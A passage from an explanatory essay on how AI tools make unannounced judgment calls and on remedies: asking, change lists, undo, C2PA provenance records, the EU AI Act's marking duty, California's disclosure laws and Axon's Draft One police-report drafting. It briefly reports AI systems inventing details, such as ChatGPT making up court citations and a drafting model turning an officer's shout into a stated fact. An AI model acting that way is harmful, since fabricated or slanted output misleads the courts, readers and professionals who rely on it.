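Designers have other ways to reveal a tool's choices without asking about all of them. Each lowers a different cost.

| Remedy | What it improves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only when the target is unclear | Fewer questions, each with a real answer | Misses harmful actions on a clear target |
| Marking uncertain parts of code | Directs the user's checking to a few places | Depends on how the tool picks the parts |
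| A list of changes | One notice covers many changes | The user has to read it |
| Undo | Makes a noticed mistake cheap | Does nothing about an unnoticed one |
| Showing two versions | Lets the user see the alternative | Becomes unwieldy with many choices |
| Standing instructions | One answer settles many later cases | The answer may not suit a new case |

Asking about an unclear target is usually worth the interruption. When someone tells an agent to delete "the old branch" and three branches fit, the user almost certainly wants something deleted, so doing nothing would almost certainly incur a penalty of 1. Picking one at random would be wrong two times in three. Asking incurs a penalty of 0.5 and gets the user what they wanted. The user is also unlikely to answer without thinking, because "yes" doesn't answer "which one?" Asking about unclear targets would not stop an agent from deleting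 a clearly named branch that holds a colleague's unsaved work, so actions that can't be undone need a separate rule.

A tool that marks parts of a text or program for the user to check has to choose the right parts. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on highlighting in code suggestions. Highlighting the parts that a programmer was likely to edit led to faster and better targeted corrections, but highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability did not.

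One likely reason is that a model's probability for a word measures how predictable the word is, not whether the user wanted it. A variable name may get a low probability simply because many names would work equally well. Code that returns an empty list after an error may get a high probability because programmers often write it, even if this user needed the error message. A good marker for silent judgment calls has to predict which choices the user would dispute.

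A list of changes lets a tool report many decisions in one notice. Chou and colleagues tested a tool for coding agents that draws a map of a project's main functions, highlights the ones an agent has just changed, and lists the changes beside the map. Eight developers used it and eight others used only a chat window. Both groups finished all three tasks and scored about the same on understanding the project. The developers with the map reported higher mental demand but less effort, and they trusted the agent less. Lower trust may be an improvement if people trusted the agent too much before, but a study of 16 people without planted errors can't show whether they did. The list also shows which parts of the project changed but not what the alternatives were.

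Undo reduces the harm of a wrong change that the user notices. In the example, a one-click reversal might reduce that harm from 2 to 0.5. The harm of a silent error stays at 10, because nobody undoes a change they don't know about, so undo works best together with a notice. With the harm of a noticed error at 0.5, acting and telling has the lowest expected harm when p is above 0.4, doing nothing has the lowest below that, and asking never does. When p is just above 0.4, though, more than half of the tool's changes would be unwanted, and users would have to keep reversing them.

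A translation tool can sometimes avoid choosing for the user. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A program that prints only one version has made a silent judgment call, probably based on the texts it learned from. A program that prints both shows the user that there was a choice and lets them pick without an extra question. Printing both works for a single sentence, but it would make a novel with a thousand such pronouns unreadable, so there it would be better to ask the translator once about each character.

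Standing instructions reduce repeated questions in a similar way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects, then examined discussions among developers on Reddit. They found that developers manage the work of supervision by focusing on planning, handing some of the checking to other agents, and putting guidance they keep repeating into reusable files. A line such as "never hide an error in the payroll code" takes a minute to write and applies to every later task. Developers can write such a rule only once they know the choice exists, so most of these rules probably follow a bad surprise. Checking by other agents is less reliable, given how often the reviewing agents in Cuadron and Gupta's test were wrong.

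### Features that are hard to refuse

An off switch is the simplest remedy for a user who doesn't want a tool's guesses at all. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) studied how software companies make AI features hard to turn off. Over four months, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI features newly added to 53 programs, including Photoshop, Slack, Google Docs and WhatsApp.

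Many of the features were added or turned on before users had any say. New databases in Notion, a program for notes and project planning, came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike other fields, could not delete. Strava, an app for tracking sport, added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off. YouTube started dubbing videos automatically, and the researchers could find a way to turn this off only for one video at a time.

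Other designs made the features easy to start by accident. In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant, while other commands required a slash. Programs also offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted to answer "no". In the calculation, a person who will never want a feature loses 0.5 if they can refuse it once and permanently, but 6 a year if the program asks again every month.

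A company that has invested heavily in AI and wants to raise its prices benefits each time someone uses the feature, while the user bears the interruption. If it set its limits by its own interests, it would give great weight to a missed opportunity to use AI and almost none to an unwanted use, so its software would act or ask at very low values of p.

Beignon and colleagues warn that their examples are not representative, because most came from programs the researchers and their contacts used. They looked for prominent AI features, so the collection can't show how many companies add such features more considerately. They judge the designs partly by the environmental impact of AI use, which is their main concern. They also accept that most of these designs don't deceive people in the usual sense, because users know they are using AI.

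A prominent AI feature can still make silent judgment calls, and companies were much less eager to publicize some related choices. Beignon and colleagues found that settings for using people's data to train AI models were often buried among other settings, and that opting out took five steps on X, formerly Twitter.

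## Records and laws that make automatic changes visible

A notice inside a program reaches only the person using it. Someone who receives the finished photograph or report can learn about automatic changes only if that information comes with the file. A provenance record is data attached to a file that records how the file was made and what was changed.

### What a C2PA record contains

The leading standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the parts. When a program makes or edits a file, it goes through these steps:

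1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, about such things as the device, the time and each edit.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds this as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, which only the signer holds.

Anyone can use the resulting manifest to check that the statements belong to this file and that nobody has tampered with them. The signature doesn't show that the statements are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification leaves judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad" to others. If a phone added invented craters to a photo of the moon and the phone's maker signed the picture as an ordinary capture, the record would pass every check.

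Every manifest starts with one of two actions. "Created" covers a new file, including a photograph at the moment of capture, and "opened" means that a program started from an existing file. Further actions such as "edited" or "enhanced" follow, and each can name the software, the time and a source type. The source types come from a list that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations, maintains. These six matter most here:

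| Source type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A device recorded a real scene | A single frame from a camera |
| Computational capture | A device combined several frames of a real scene | A phone's night photograph |
| Algorithmically enhanced | An algorithm made a minor correction | Removing red eyes |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | A generative model corrected or added to existing material | Generative zoom |
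| Trained algorithmic media | A trained model made the content without existing media as its main input | A picture made from a written prompt |
| Human edits | A person made the changes | Cropping by hand |

The third and fourth types are hard to separate because a trained noise filter and a generative zoom can use related networks, and the company that makes the tool decides which label it writes. The label can also overstate the AI's role. In one of C2PA's examples, a generative model enhances an existing picture, and the record gives that action the type "trained algorithmic media". The label describes what the model contributed in that step, so a website that displayed it without the action could make a lightly enhanced photograph look like an invented one.

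C2PA also lets a program record which region of a picture, document, recording or video the AI changed. That is much more useful to a reader than a label for the whole file, but C2PA has no source type to show whether the user asked for the change.

### One photograph from phone to website

Google's Pixel phones have attached C2PA records to their photographs since the Pixel 10 in 2025. Suppose someone uses one of these phones to photograph a distant shop sign, and the zoom's generative model gets a letter wrong.

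| Stage | What happens to the picture | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| The phone takes the picture | A generative model sharpens the sign | The phone writes and signs a first manifest, with a source type that reveals the generative step |
| The photographer edits it in a program that supports C2PA | They crop it and brighten it | The program adds a second manifest, which points to the first and lists "opened" and then "edited" |
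| A newspaper's website prepares it for publication | Software shrinks and recompresses it | Software without C2PA support drops the record, or keeps one whose hash no longer matches |
| A reader takes a screenshot | The reader's device makes a new file | The new file has no record of the phone or the edit |

In the second stage, the design works as intended. Cropping changes the picture, so the first hash no longer matches and the program computes a new one. The history survives because the new manifest lists the old file as an "ingredient".

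The record usually breaks at the third stage. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* warns that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. If the newspaper's software keeps the old manifest without updating it, a checking program will report a mismatch, even though the newspaper did nothing dishonest. C2PA allows the record to be stored in a separate file, which protects it from software that mishandles it, but the reader then has to find that file.

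A reader can learn very little from a missing record. The photograph might have come from an old phone or passed through a website that strips metadata, or somebody might have removed the record. Only an intact record is informative, so the scheme depends on every program in the chain preserving it.

An invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture itself, can survive shrinking and compression. It typically identifies the system that made or altered the picture but doesn't show which letter on the sign is wrong.

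### The marking duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as generated or manipulated.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Within Article 50, it replaced only the paragraph on codes of practice, so the marking duty and its exceptions kept their wording. It did change the timing. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

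Most cases relevant to silent judgment calls depend on two exceptions, one for systems that assist with standard editing and one for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A third exception concerns law enforcement. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. An edit goes beyond that if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Courts may eventually interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

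The Commission lists spellchecking as an example of exempt editing and excludes single words from the marking duty altogether, so a phone that changes "Dhruti" to "Dorito" doesn't have to mark the change. The Commission does say that an exempt correction leaves the meaning unchanged, and this one does not. But the exception depends on the kind of help the system provides, so one bad correction probably wouldn't remove it. The duty probably doesn't apply to Excel's date conversion either, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

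The Commission's guidelines can be read either way when a phone adds craters to a photo of the moon. The Commission exempts sharpening, noise removal and even "pixel filling" for clarity, but it also says that standard editing generates nothing new. A phone maker could call the added craters a sharper version of what the user photographed, and a critic could call them new content. The maker can fairly argue that adding craters to the real moon doesn't change the photo's meaning. That argument is weak if the phone draws craters on the sun or changes a word on a sign, because the picture then shows something that wasn't there.

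The phone can't distinguish these outcomes as it takes the picture, because software that could tell the sun from the moon wouldn't have confused them. A cautious maker would mark every picture its generative model changed, but the Commission doesn't require marks for small changes, even from a system that also makes large ones.

The exempt edits explicitly include dynamic range compression and equalisation, which are most of what an automatic mastering service does to a song. The word "style" leaves some doubt. A service that gives a quiet folk recording the bass and loudness of a dance track has arguably changed its style, though a human engineer could do the same with ordinary tools. A system like SonicMaster, which rebuilds the whole song from a compact code, has a weaker claim to the exception than one that only adjusts an equaliser's settings.

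The Commission also exempts translations and transcriptions, but requires a mark on summaries and rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. A tool that rewrote a proposal's results would therefore have to mark the text, while a translation tool that chose "he" for a pronoun that could also mean "she" would not. The duty doesn't cover source code or the comments in it, so a coding agent can choose how a login system stores passwords without marking anything.

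These boundaries suit the duty's purpose, which is to help people recognise synthetic content and avoid deception. Marking every corrected spelling would soon make the marks meaningless. But the boundaries also exempt many small decisions that a professional would want to know about, and providers don't have to keep a full history of changes even when the duty applies. The applicant may learn from a mark that AI altered the proposal, but not that 37% became 95%.

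### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have assessed as adequate. Signatories attach digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark (IPTC, 2026). According to IPTC, C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of this metadata, though the code doesn't name it. Signatories also promise not to remove existing marks from material that their AI systems transform, where technically feasible, and to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027. A fuller record of a file's history is optional.

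By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the part for providers. Apple, Samsung, Xiaomi and Adobe were not on that list. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and prove compliance some other way. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

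The website was the weak point in the photograph's journey. The European Commission encourages online platforms to preserve the marks voluntarily, but the duty in Article 50(2) applies to the companies that provide AI systems.

### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act distinguishes latent disclosures, which are data in the file that software can read, from manifest disclosures, which a person can see or hear.

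| In force from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Generative AI services with more than a million monthly users | Add latent disclosures, offer users a manifest one, and provide a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Online platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute and let users see it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices | Give users the option of a latent disclosure in what they record |

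According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), state authorities can seek civil penalties under the Act, but private citizens can't sue. The platform threshold comes from Orrick (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 853* moved the first stage from January to August 2026 and set the later ones. It also forbids large platforms to knowingly strip standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. If platforms comply, more of the records that phones write will survive an upload. A newspaper's own website would probably be unaffected, since the rule is aimed at social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search.

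The camera rule doesn't require a phone to disclose that it filled in part of a picture. According to Digital Policy Alert, the required disclosure is on by default and must give the manufacturer's name, the device's model, and the time and date. A 2028 phone could record all of these accurately and still add craters to a photo of the sun. If regulators treat the phone's generative zoom as a generative AI service, the maker might also fall under the first stage, and the latent disclosure would then have to cover the AI's part.

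The California Act's disclosure duties apply to images, video and audio. The legislature removed "text" from the operative sections, as LexBlog points out, so the Act does not require disclosure for an AI-written letter or medical note. California has passed a separate, stricter law for police reports.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. A language model, at launch a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative for the officer's report, without using the video.

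Software that drafts police reports from audio has to make many judgment calls. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" during an arrest, the audio establishes only that the officer said it. A draft that reads "the man resisted" presents the officer's remark as fact, and that choice may matter more than anything else in the report. Prosecutors use reports to decide on charges, and an officer may reread one before testifying a year later.

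Axon built several checks into the software. The officer must fill in or delete bracketed gaps in the draft and confirm that the text is accurate before using it. A police department can also have the software insert obviously false sentences to catch officers who don't read the draft, though these don't test whether an officer would notice a plausible error.

Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police in September 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI tools for now. They described a draft that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. They also worried that officers would certify a report under penalty of perjury and later find an error the software had introduced.

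In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency*. The group's main complaint was that Draft One didn't keep the first draft. Once the officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written or what the officer had corrected. If the report later conflicted with the video, the officer could blame the software, and the defence couldn't test that claim. The group quoted an Axon product manager as saying that the company deliberately didn't store drafts because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

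Axon replied that Draft One follows the way police have always written reports, with departments keeping the approved version and discarding the working ones, and that the recording survives as the original evidence. Both points have some merit. Nobody expects an officer to save every deleted sentence, and a defence lawyer can compare the final report with the video. But an officer writing alone is the source of every sentence, whereas a sentence in a Draft One report may come from the officer or the model, and the recording can't show which of them chose the word "resisted".

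California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police to disclose when a report was written wholly or partly with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the draft came from.

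Unlike the EU's mark, the saved draft lets a lawyer compare the two versions and see that the model wrote "resisted" and the officer left it in, but not whether the officer considered the word.

### Who answers for the result

Like the officer's signature, other rules make people responsible for the output of software they use. OpenAI has long told customers in its terms of use to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it or sharing it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers remain fully responsible for work they produce with generative AI, and how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task.

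A client or patient needs one identifiable person who answers for the work, and that person usually knows far more about the case than the tool's maker. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had chosen to use ChatGPT and could have looked the cases up.

The case for holding the user responsible is weaker when a photographer didn't know that the phone had rewritten a sign. The maker knew that the feature could do this, and displaying a warning would have taken much less work than having every photographer check every sign. A contract that puts all the responsibility on the user gives the maker less reason to provide that warning. Large customers can negotiate terms such as keeping first drafts, logging automatic changes and giving notice before switching on a new feature,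 but freelance photographers mostly can't.

Disclosure laws can make the professional's position worse. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires people who use AI in their work to label deep fakes, which include manipulated pictures of real places or objects that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's test is objective and doesn't require intent to deceive. A news photographer could in principle have to label a picture because of a change the phone made without notice, although a regulator might well decide that one wrong letter in a photo doesn't make it a deep fake.

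A professional can also first learn of an automatic change from the label shown to the audience. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had taken with ordinary cameras and retouched with common editing tools. Photographers complained that the label made real pictures look fake, and Meta changed it to "AI info". The new label no longer implied that AI had made the picture, but it gave viewers even less information about what the AI had done.

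Still, photographers can also use a record meant for the audience, if they look at it before sending the picture. Picture desks could check it as routinely as they check captions. The record has to be specific to help. On a phone that processes every photograph, "Edited with AI" would become another notice that people stop reading. If the record marked the shop sign as the altered region, the photographer would know to walk over and read the sign.
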